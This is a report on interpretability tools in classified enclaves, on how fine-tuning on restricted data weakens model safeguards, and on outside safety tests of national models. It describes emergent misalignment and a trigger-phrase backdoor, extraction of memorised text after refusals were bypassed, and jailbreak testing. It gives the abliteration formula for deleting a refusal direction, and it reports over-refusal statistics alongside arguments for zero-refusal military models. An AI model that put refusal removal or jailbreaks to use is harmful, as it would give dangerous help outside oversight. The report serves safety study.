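Investigators often have to examine a model's internals to find out why it caused an incident, because its written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. Interpretability researchers build tools for this and release most of them for free, so an enclave should be able to get them easily. Making the tools work there and finding people who can use them is harder.

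### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, and each list has 1,152 numbers.

Suppose a researcher gives a model the words "The capital of Italy is" and it continues with "Rome". The researcher then runs "The capital of France is" and saves the activations for "France" from one of the middle layers. The researcher reruns the sentence about Italy, replacing the activations for "Italy" at that layer with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the later layers were using those activations to identify the country. If it still answers "Rome", they were getting the country from somewhere else. Repeating this at every layer shows where the model uses the information.

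The open library TransformerLens loads more than 9,000 open models. With a few lines of code, a researcher can use it to save, edit, remove or replace any activation while the model runs.

Raw activations are hard to read, because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the list as a much longer one, with up to 262,144 entries for Gemma 3 1B, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal disclaimers or steps in a calculation. In its basic form, training minimises

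‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x is the original list, c is the long list and x̂ is the copy of x that the autoencoder rebuilds from c. The first term grows when the copy is poor, the second grows when many features are active, and α sets the balance between them.

Researchers can also use a model's internals to restrain it. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) describe a model with one kind of internal activity capped so that it resists drifting into harmful behaviour or flattery. They invite readers to attack the model and warn that it isn't unbreakable.

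Much of this work appears on Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring models' features. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, shows how quickly the tools change. An enclave that copied everything available in April 2026 would have missed natural language autoencoders, which arrived in May, and a fast new engine released in August.

| Open tool | What it is for |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Saving and changing activations in open models |
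| NNsight | The same, including on very large models that run elsewhere |
| interp-engine | The same, at close to a model's normal running speed |
| SAELens | Training and loading sparse autoencoders |
| Circuit Tracer | Tracing which features led to an answer |
| Natural language autoencoders | Describing activations in ordinary sentences |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Ready-made sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models |

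### Easy to carry in, hard to send back

An enclave can bring in any of these, along with the papers that explain them. If it holds the weights of a closed model, as Los Alamos does with o3, it also has better access to that model than most academics do.

The open tools don't fit o3, though. TransformerLens needs an adapter for each type of model, to match the model's parts to the library's standard names, and OpenAI hasn't published o3's design. Nor has anyone published sparse autoencoders for it. Los Alamos would have to get the adapter and the autoencoders from OpenAI or make them. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the suite took about 110 petabytes of storage and over a trillion trained parameters. That covered every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters, and a laboratory studying one layer of one model would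 need far less. Making the tools for o3 would still be a research project, whereas an agency that runs Gemma could start by downloading Gemma Scope 2.

Far less comes out of an air-gapped network than goes in. When TransformerLens 3.0, the library's biggest release so far, came out in April 2026, Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, asked users to report anything that had stopped working. Users on a classified network need an official's approval to share an error message. They could instead reproduce the fault on an unclassified computer with a public model such as GPT-2 and report that, which would reveal little more than that somebody uses the library. But they can't do this for faults that appear only in the secret model.

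Findings about the model itself are harder to release. A sparse autoencoder trained on intelligence reports is probably as secret as the reports, because its features reflect what the reports are about, and researchers label features by looking at the passages that activate them. General methods are easier to release. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that countries can share much of their safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. For example, an agency that found a better way to train autoencoders could demonstrate it on Gemma and publish the results, if officials were willing and staff repeated the experiment on that model.

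### Importing one library

On an ordinary computer, one command downloads and installs TransformerLens and everything it depends on. DepScope's *transformer-lens*, an entry in an index of software packages, lists 22 dependencies, one of them twice, and many of those have dependencies of their own. For an enclave, somebody must collect all of these on a connected machine, choosing versions that work together and run on the enclave's hardware. Venado's main processors use the Arm design, so packages built only for the more common Intel type won't run on them.

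Next, staff scan everything and take it across the air gap. The scan has to include model files, since some older formats can run hidden instructions when a program opens them. Some of the packages normally use the internet. One downloads models from Hugging Face, and another sends experiment logs to an online service. Inside the enclave, staff have to supply the models by hand and keep the logs on a local machine.

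Approval can take much longer than all of this. US agencies must give each computer system an Authorization to Operate, and Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, follows an imaginary drone project through the process. The project's manager first has to find an official with the authority and time to approve the system, but no directory of such officials exists. At least one real project faced a backlog of more than a year. The manager then has to find out what that official wants, choose several hundred security controls, document them and wait for an assessor, who may know nothing about AI. If the system will hold the most sensitive intelligence, it needs a second approval from the intelligence agencies, whose directories the manager can't see. After approval, any "significant" change may need another review, and the rules don't define "significant" precisely.

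Carroll searched public and internal government sources and found no official figures on how long approval takes, so there is no documented time for classified networks in particular. The available figures cover federal or military software generally. A cybersecurity firm that surveyed 20 of its own projects found that some took up to 36 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that approval can take two years, by which time a model is out of date, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, published by the US military's news service, DVIDS, describes an Army pipeline of automated checks that cut approval from seven months to an average of two hours.

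New versions of TransformerLens come out much faster than most of these approvals are granted. The *transformer-lens* page on piwheels, another package index, lists 23 releases in the year to 19 June 2025, or one every 16 days. At that rate, an agency would fall behind as follows.

| Approval time | Source of the figure | Releases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Army pipeline | Usually none |
| 7 months | The Army before the pipeline | 13 |
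| 2 years | Stanley's upper figure | 46 |
| 3 years | Slowest of the 20 projects | 69 |

The lower rows probably overstate the delay for a library, because they describe whole systems. A library added to a research computer that already has approval might pass as a minor change. Carroll also says that pre-approved computing platforms can cover more than 80% of an application's security controls. But Carroll warns that the dramatic successes come from programmes that had already built automated checks and a relationship with an official, so a laboratory importing its first interpretability tool shouldn't expect approval in two hours.

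The process may also get faster. The Army was close to adopting continuous approval for software in April 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a rule that took effect in September, promotes software reuse. It is too early to tell what difference either has made, especially on classified networks.

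Being 13 releases behind may not matter if the model is just as old, because an old copy of TransformerLens keeps working with the model it was installed for. The old copy becomes a problem when the agency gets a new model, or when its staff want to repeat a new experiment whose code needs version 3.0. Version 3.0 also no longer adjusts models' weights automatically when it loads them, so a script written for the old version can give different numbers unless the user turns the adjustment back on.

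An enclave that runs old versions of interpretability tools also keeps their bugs. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes checking the new engine against other interpretability software on more than 50 models. The comparison exposed several cases where the other software gave wrong results, which Lin helped to fix. An enclave using one of the faulty versions would keep getting wrong results until it imported the fix. Security fixes would also arrive late. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that TransformerLens now builds on, reached version 5.22.0 on 29 October 2026. By 6 November it had received two more patches, the second of which tightened security, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes*.

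### Why a tool may not fit a fine-tuned copy

The ready-made autoencoders for an open model learned from the original's activations, and an agency that fine-tunes the model changes those.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured the effect with the public Gemma Scope 2 tools. Chopra made four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, each trained on one task: logical reasoning, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests, or calling other software. The first three used 2,000 training examples and the last only 50. Chopra then ran the same test passages through the original and each copy and compared their activations at three layers, first as raw numbers and then as autoencoder features. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The results for layer 22, the deepest of the three,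 were:

| Fine-tuning task | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling other software | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw activations barely changed, but the features changed a lot. This is probably partly because these autoencoders count a feature as zero unless it passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and a feature's strength falls from 1.05 to 0.98, the feature is then counted as zero. A few very large values can also dominate the raw comparison and hide changes in the rest. At layer 7, near the start of the model, the features stayed much closer to the original, with similarities of 0.87 to 0.95.

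A low score could mean that the autoencoder has stopped working or that the model itself has changed. Chopra treats the shift as a real change in the model, and some features should change because the copy has learned something. But an agency couldn't tell from this score alone whether a feature labelled "refusal" still meant refusal in its own copy. An alarm built on that feature might stop triggering for either reason.

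Other researchers got more encouraging results from a more direct test of fit, in which they replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In 2024, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that autoencoders trained on the original Mistral-7B and on a small Qwen model did about as well on the chat versions as autoencoders trained for those versions. The transfer failed on an early Gemma model, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, which produces text by a different method, and found a good fit at every layer tested except the deepest.

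Both kinds of result can be right, because an old autoencoder may rebuild a fine-tuned model's activations quite well while using different features. In these experiments, transfer worked worst in the deep layers and after heavy changes to the weights. That is a bad sign for an agency that trains a model on billions of words of intercepted conversation, which would probably change the weights far more than Chopra's largest runs, which used 2,000 examples. Google DeepMind did not rely on transfer for Gemma Scope 2 either. According to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder for an original model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model.

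An enclave has everything it needs to do the same. It could first compare how well the old autoencoder reconstructs activations from the original model and from the enclave's own copy, then train the autoencoder further if it does much worse on the copy. This should take less compute than training a new one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* found that starting with an autoencoder transferred from a smaller model could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

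Staff could also compare the original and fine-tuned models directly. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models, so researchers can look for concepts that fine-tuning added. Early crosscoders could make a concept look new when the original model already had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identified this problem and a way to reduce it. An agency that had imported the earlier method but not the correction might have spent months investigating concepts that fine-tuning had not added.

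### Who would use the tools?

Interpretability is a small field, though there is no official count of its researchers, and parts of it depend on very few people. TransformerLens has many contributors but one primary maintainer, Larson, who took over in February 2026 when the previous one had to step back. Chopra, who ran the fine-tuning experiment, is an independent researcher.

Public figures also don't show how many of these people could get a clearance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the world do this work and 400 are US citizens. If a quarter of those 400 would accept vetting and move to a secure site, and a fifth of that group would also give up publishing, all the American enclaves combined would have 20 people to draw on. Smaller countries would start with far fewer.

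A ban on publishing deters interpretability researchers, as it does testers, because someone who spends three years in an enclave may have nothing to show the next employer. But secret agencies have long recruited excellent mathematicians on the same terms. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, worked out what is now called RSA encryption, four years before three researchers at MIT invented it independently. So researchers can do good work under a publishing ban, but GCHQ kept Cocks's result secret until 1997, and nobody outside the agency could build on it before then.

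Secrecy probably harms interpretability more than it harmed Cocks's work, because a mathematician can check a proof alone. An explanation of why a model did something is easier to get wrong, and other researchers catch the errors by rerunning the work on other models with other software, as Lin and Minder and colleagues did. Chopra published all the code, so anyone can repeat that experiment too. In an enclave, a few close colleagues may be the only people who check an explanation, and an official who wants to deploy the model may be happy to accept it.

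AI can make up for some of the missing staff. Larson is building a tool that has Claude draft the adapters for new models, and Lin built interp-engine with AI help and expects other people's AI agents to use it. Even Chopra's experiment relied on outside AI, using GPT-5.4-mini to categorize feature descriptions fetched from Neuronpedia over the internet. An enclave could import the descriptions and sort them with its own model. If that model is also the one under investigation, staff would need another way to check its work.

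### What defence and intelligence agencies have funded

Defence agencies pay for this kind of research, mostly outside enclaves. The largest recent effort is AI Forge, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI. Its founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 research challenges, five of them on interpretability. It states that "Interpretability methods do not currently scale", and warns that automated explanations could be fluent but wrong, leading people to trust a model too much. One challenge is how to find the cause of a failure that emerges over many steps when the investigator can't see inside the model. An agency that only rents a model on a supplier's servers would be in that position.

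University teams will do the research, with access to frontier companies' models and computing power. DARPA planned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. The challenges came from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Officials who use models on secret systems could tell uncleared researchers which problems to work on without showing them the data, which gets around part of the air gap. But the researchers won't find out whether a solution works on those systems unless someone with access tells them.

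IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, has worked on narrower problems. Its TrojAI programme looked for backdoors, and NIST ran public contests for it and released the test models. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported in April that IARPA was considering a successor, partly to train models on classified data that would "not spew out that data if you ask them nicely". Another IARPA programme, BENGAL, studies bias, unreliable sources and ways to make a model forget sensitive information. IARPA (2023) said the programme's researchers would deliver independently validated prototype software to the intelligence agencies. DARPA expects participants in its CLARA programme, which combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning, to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence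 (AI) and machine learning*.

All of these programmes develop methods, but there seems to be no public account of anyone in any country using an interpretability tool on a model inside an enclave. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes plans to run AI agents on classified systems and to train models with up to trillions of parameters, but doesn't mention interpretability. The fact sheet is short and covers hardware and software, and the weapons laboratories employ people who could do interpretability work, so they may have started without announcing it.

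## What does training on restricted data do to a model's safeguards?

The Pentagon has also discussed a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a US defence official. Models on the department's secret networks could already read such data to answer questions, but they were not trained on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that the plan would make surveillance reports and battlefield assessments part of the models themselves.

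The training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified work, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the trained models performed. It is less clear who would own the new weights, though weights that contain secrets could hardly go back to the company.

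There is no public sign that the classified training has started. The May 2026 agreements with eight companies concern using AI on secret networks. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. The government-tuned models that Vincent described are on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the platform gained its own ChatGPT on 31 August after months of security testing.

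Models may be trained on classified data before the Pentagon has finished its rules for testing them. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's summary of the annual defence act, reports that the act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

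Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of polite refusals. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model for some other purpose, usually with data that does nothing to reinforce refusal.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from about 6% to 32%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from almost nothing to 16%.

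A much larger experiment followed in November 2026. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five harmless datasets. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and counted its refusals as weakened if it complied with at least 10 percentage points more of them than the original did. By that measure, 84 of the 138 had weakened. Most of the runs used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on to the model, and only 1,600 examples. The LoRA results for the seven main models were:

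| Training data | Versions with weakened refusals | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | Median 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | Median 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 15 of 21 | Median 15 points |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except 23 to 35 in one model |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

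Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on maths problems, but offered a plan after training on Alpaca. Retraining all the model's weights weakened its safeguards more than training LoRA add-ons did. The original Llama complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on general or programming instructions, the versions with LoRA add-ons complied with 34% to 59%, and the versions with all their weights retrained complied with 54% to 84%.

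Training on maths problems can weaken safeguards, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on the same maths dataset, also with LoRA, and reports a substantial loss of safety. Different training settings or tests may explain the disagreement. An agency therefore can't assume that its model will stay safe just because a study found its type of data harmless.

Cao and colleagues also examined why the refusals weakened. For each original model, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the activations for harmful requests had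 shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models that complied more. So the information that a request was harmful was still present, but it led to a refusal less often.

This simpler probe kept working after fine-tuning, whereas the autoencoder features in Chopra's experiment changed a lot, which is fairly good news for an enclave. But the five datasets had little to do with violence, so the probe might do less well after training on military data. Training a model on thousands of targeting reports teaches it that questions about killing people are routine, which could weaken the distinction the probe relies on.

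Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards if the data resemble harmful material. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues selected harmless training examples that looked like harmful ones to the model and found that fine-tuning on them degraded safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) selected harmless recordings in a similar way, and after fine-tuning on them, the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87%. Both studies deliberately selected the riskiest examples, but an intelligence agency's files may contain many such examples without any selection.

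### When bad behaviour spreads beyond its subject

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to, on subjects that never came up in the fine-tuning data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Weak refusals, by contrast, make a model dangerous only when somebody asks it for something harmful.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't requested and the answers didn't mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. Another version had a backdoor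 and misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger phrase.

Estimates of how often narrow training causes misalignment vary a lot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four of its models, whether the training data were bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. The difference may partly reflect the first paper's stricter standard, which required misalignment to be consistent across repeated runs. If size increases the risk, it would be higher for the near-frontier models that agencies most want to adapt.

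Researchers don't agree on an explanation either. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona already latent in the model, while others emphasise the intentions that the training data imply, or properties of the training process.

The explanation matters for an enclave because most intelligence reports describe troop movements or transcribe phone calls. They aren't examples of an AI giving bad advice, so they may carry little risk of this kind. Training a model to write convincing false messages or break into computers is closer to Betley's experiment. If implied intentions are the cause, an agency could reduce the risk by stating the lawful purpose of each task in the training data, as with the security class. Nobody has publicly tested this with real military data.

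### Secrets that stay in the weights

Training a model on a document raises the probability it gives to each word in the document, given the words before it. When a passage appears often enough, a large model may learn to reproduce it exactly. If hundreds of reports name the same informant in a certain town, an analyst who isn't allowed to open any of them could get the name by asking the model.

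In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages from its training data. They had it generate a large amount of text, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting much longer passages from commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word after they bypassed its refusals, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

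A model is much less likely to reproduce a secret that occurs in one report than a famous novel that appears in its training data many times. But the Claude result shows that a model trained to refuse can still contain the text. An enclave therefore can't rely on refusals to protect memorised secrets, especially as training on those secrets may weaken the refusals.

The danger is mostly inside the enclave. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, told MIT Technology Review that the secrets would be unlikely to become public, since the models would be for military use only. But Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that staff could learn things above their clearance if the whole department shared one model. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026) in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that "compartmentalization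 goes out the window," and gave the example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the real names of agents in Asia.

An agency could train a separate model for each group of secrets, but many staff have access to several groups, and each combination would need its own model. With ten groups there are 1,023 possible combinations (2^10 − 1). Even if only fifty of them occur, the agency would have to train and test fifty models.

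The alternative is to leave the secrets out of the weights and let the model look them up. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library of documents the user is allowed to see and passes the relevant ones to the model with the question. The Iraq analyst's library has no reports on China, so the model can't reveal them. Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares documents for these libraries and has an interest in recommending them, but the logic is sound. Looking up documents also doesn't change the weights, so it avoids weakening the model's refusals or causing emergent misalignment.

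Giving a model documents with each question can't do everything that training does. Unit 8200 wanted a model that understood spoken Arabic dialects, and a few transcripts with each question won't teach a model a dialect, just as a few examples won't teach it to read an unfamiliar kind of radar image. For questions of fact, such as how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, looking up the latest report is probably better than training, because the weights would soon be out of date.

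### Why the maker's tests stop applying

The maker's tests cover only the version before fine-tuning, and test results for one fine-tuned version only partly predict those for the next. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random starting conditions. The share of harmful requests answered typically differed by 5 percentage points among the three versions, and by 26 in the worst case. An agency that retrains its model on new intelligence every month would have to repeat its tests each time.

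For the same reason, the Pentagon's trial with unclassified data can't establish that classified training is safe. The trial may well show whether the training makes a model better at its job. But refusals depended heavily on which data was used for training, and satellite images are very different from agents' reports. Safety tests would have to start again with the classified data.

The company that made the model is the obvious choice to run these tests, because it knows how it trained the model to refuse, which attacks worked on earlier versions and what normal behaviour looks like. But under the reported plan its staff would rarely see the classified data, and without it they would struggle to tell whether the model had memorised a secret or made one up. They also couldn't take the changed weights back to the office to compare them with the originals using the company's own tools.

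Cleared employees can fill part of this gap. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises to have cleared engineers and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". If they have access to the fine-tuned weights, they could run many of the company's tests inside the enclave. But there would be few of them, and they still couldn't share the details with uncleared colleagues.

### Models made to refuse less

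Some military users regard weaker refusals as an improvement. Soldiers deal with violence and have to understand terrorists' methods to defend against them. A commercial model trained to avoid these subjects may refuse a legitimate question from someone who has no time to rephrase it. Civilian companies can face a similar problem when they investigate a break-in, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, because the attack code they need to understand looks the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it.

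FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, tried to measure the problem in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that an AI model might treat as unsafe. The team tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions.

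| Model | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model | 3.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B after removal of its refusals | 69.5% |

The veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal, so GPT 5.2 would refuse less of a soldier's ordinary work than the 96% it refused in the test. Still, the public model most willing to answer American soldiers' questions came from a Chinese company, which is awkward for the Pentagon.

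The table also shows that EdgeRunner's military fine-tuning barely changed gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate on these questions. This is surprising because fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident. Since that evidently doesn't happen in every model, a customer who wants refusals gone may have to remove them on purpose.

EdgeRunner did this with a technique called abliteration. It runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, r̂ once scaled to length 1, that is closely linked to refusing. It then changes the weight matrices W that feed into the model's activations:

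W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This deletes the part of each matrix's output that points along r̂. In a toy model with two activations where r̂ is (1, 0), a matrix that previously produced (3, 4) now produces (0, 4). EdgeRunner used a program that tried 10,000 settings for how strongly to do this in each layer. The answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, while scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

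The side effects on safety are harder to judge. The prompts that defined r̂ were the program's general-purpose defaults rather than lawful military questions, so it is not obvious how the edit could separate a bomb-disposal officer's question about explosives from a request for help covering up a war crime. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a model that never refuses makes those orders slightly easier to carry out. FitzGerald and colleagues nevertheless argue that the goal for closed military models should be zero refusals, reached through deeper training than abliteration.

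Training a model to answer only the legitimate questions would be more precise. *Safety Offset Learning* studies a civilian version of this approach, training models on harmless requests they used to refuse, and examines when they also become willing to answer harmful ones.

The Pentagon may have sought something similar from OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that Biddle obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document calls for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the Pentagon had asked for this wording in an early draft, but that OpenAI rejected it and the final contract left it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle hours later to disregard that.

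### What an enclave can repair

An agency that holds a model's weights, unlike an ordinary customer of a closed model, can save copies at intervals during training and test each one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually master their task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of the gain on the task. Stopping early does less to preserve refusals. In the runs where Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after an eighth of the training, out of an eventual 22.

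Better training methods can protect refusals more directly. *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal patterns linked to refusing while the model learns something new. When models were trained on maths problems, it kept them much safer than ordinary LoRA did, and their maths scores stayed competitive. An agency could also repeat the original safety training after its own. The model's maker would have to supply the examples, but these contain no state secrets and can enter through a data diode. The fine-tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful, so the repeated training may only have to reconnect that information to refusing.

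Filtering is more useful against leaks than against emergent misalignment. Software can replace informants' names with codes before training, and a model can't memorise a name that isn't in its training data. Filtering seems to do little against emergent misalignment, at least when applied to a model's original training data. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this, and the filtered model still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, as the other models did.

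Some repairs also hide a fault instead of removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that reduced misalignment, but certain triggers, including a few harmless prompts, could still bring it out. Standard test questions could easily miss these triggers. Cleared staff are better placed to find them because they know what analysts' real requests and documents look like. They could write pairs of lawful and unlawful requests about the same operation, put both in the agency's usual report format, and check after each round of training that the model still treats them differently.

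## How have national and near-frontier models fared when outsiders tested them?

A model that an agency never fine-tunes can still have weak safeguards if its maker didn't build strong ones. No test results from inside an enclave are public, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of released models, both sovereign models from several countries and near-frontier models from companies in China and the United States.

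Released models may differ from the ones in enclaves. They may be better protected than models outsiders never see, because a developer that expects strangers to attack its model has a reason to prepare it, and one that fears the results can keep its model private. But testers tend to pick models that worry them, which would make the published results look worse. Some enclaves don't use a national model at all, such as Los Alamos, which runs OpenAI's o3.

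### Ten models from 2024

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from six countries. It classed a model as sovereign if mainly domestic companies or institutions had developed it, usually with ties to a national AI plan or public money. The model's training data also had to reflect the country's languages and culture, and its backers had to present it as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. This definition doesn't require state control, so it includes commercial models such as France's Mistral and China's Qwen2.

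The team tested the safeguards by putting each of ten harmful requests, on subjects from remotely detonated bombs to self-harm, into 75 jailbreak templates from a public tool, for a total of 750 attempts per model. The published results leave out two of the ten models, GPT-4o and South Korea's HyperClovaX, and add a larger Llama model.

| Model | Developer | Direct requests that worked | Jailbreak attempts that worked |
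|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta, US | 1 of 10 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta, US | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | 2 of 10 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | 0 of 10 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
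| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |

The Thai and Nordic models are the most informative because their developers made them by training Llama3-8B further on local text. Jailbreaks worked 2.2 times as often on the Thai version as on the original, and 4.5 times as often on the Nordic one. The Nordic model also showed no gain in local knowledge, answering 61% of a set of questions about Norway correctly, compared with 62% for the original Llama.

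The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the models differ in almost every way. The test also used only one attack method and ten requests. Two of those requests asked for essays defending colonialism or slavery, which are less dangerous than bomb instructions. All these models came out in 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Korean or French developers release now.

### A United Nations system built on Apertus

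A more recent test involves Apertus, the public Swiss model. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) used it to build a system that looks up answers in World Bank documents. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff from UNICC and the Swiss university EPFL tested this system before its public release. They then replaced Apertus with GPT-5, kept the lookup software the same, and asked both versions the same questions.

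| Test | Apertus version | GPT-5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that worked, HarmBench (320) | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests that worked, StrongREJECT (313) | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Harmful requests that worked, JailbreakBench (100) | 0% | 0% |
| Off-topic questions declined (200) | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Questions the documents can't answer declined (496) | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers from one document (189) | 69.0% | 84.7% |
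| Correct answers, mostly from several documents (136) | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| False assumptions left uncorrected (110) | 92.7% | 81.8% |

The result in the first row depends on which scorer is used. The scoring model that comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, gave the Apertus version only 2.2%. But it failed on almost half of Apertus's answers because they were too long. The 12.8% comes from a second scorer that could process all of them.

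UNICC and EPFL call their evaluation independent, but UNICC runs the system and EPFL is one of the universities that trained Apertus, so neither is fully an outsider. Their unflattering results suggest that they tested it honestly.

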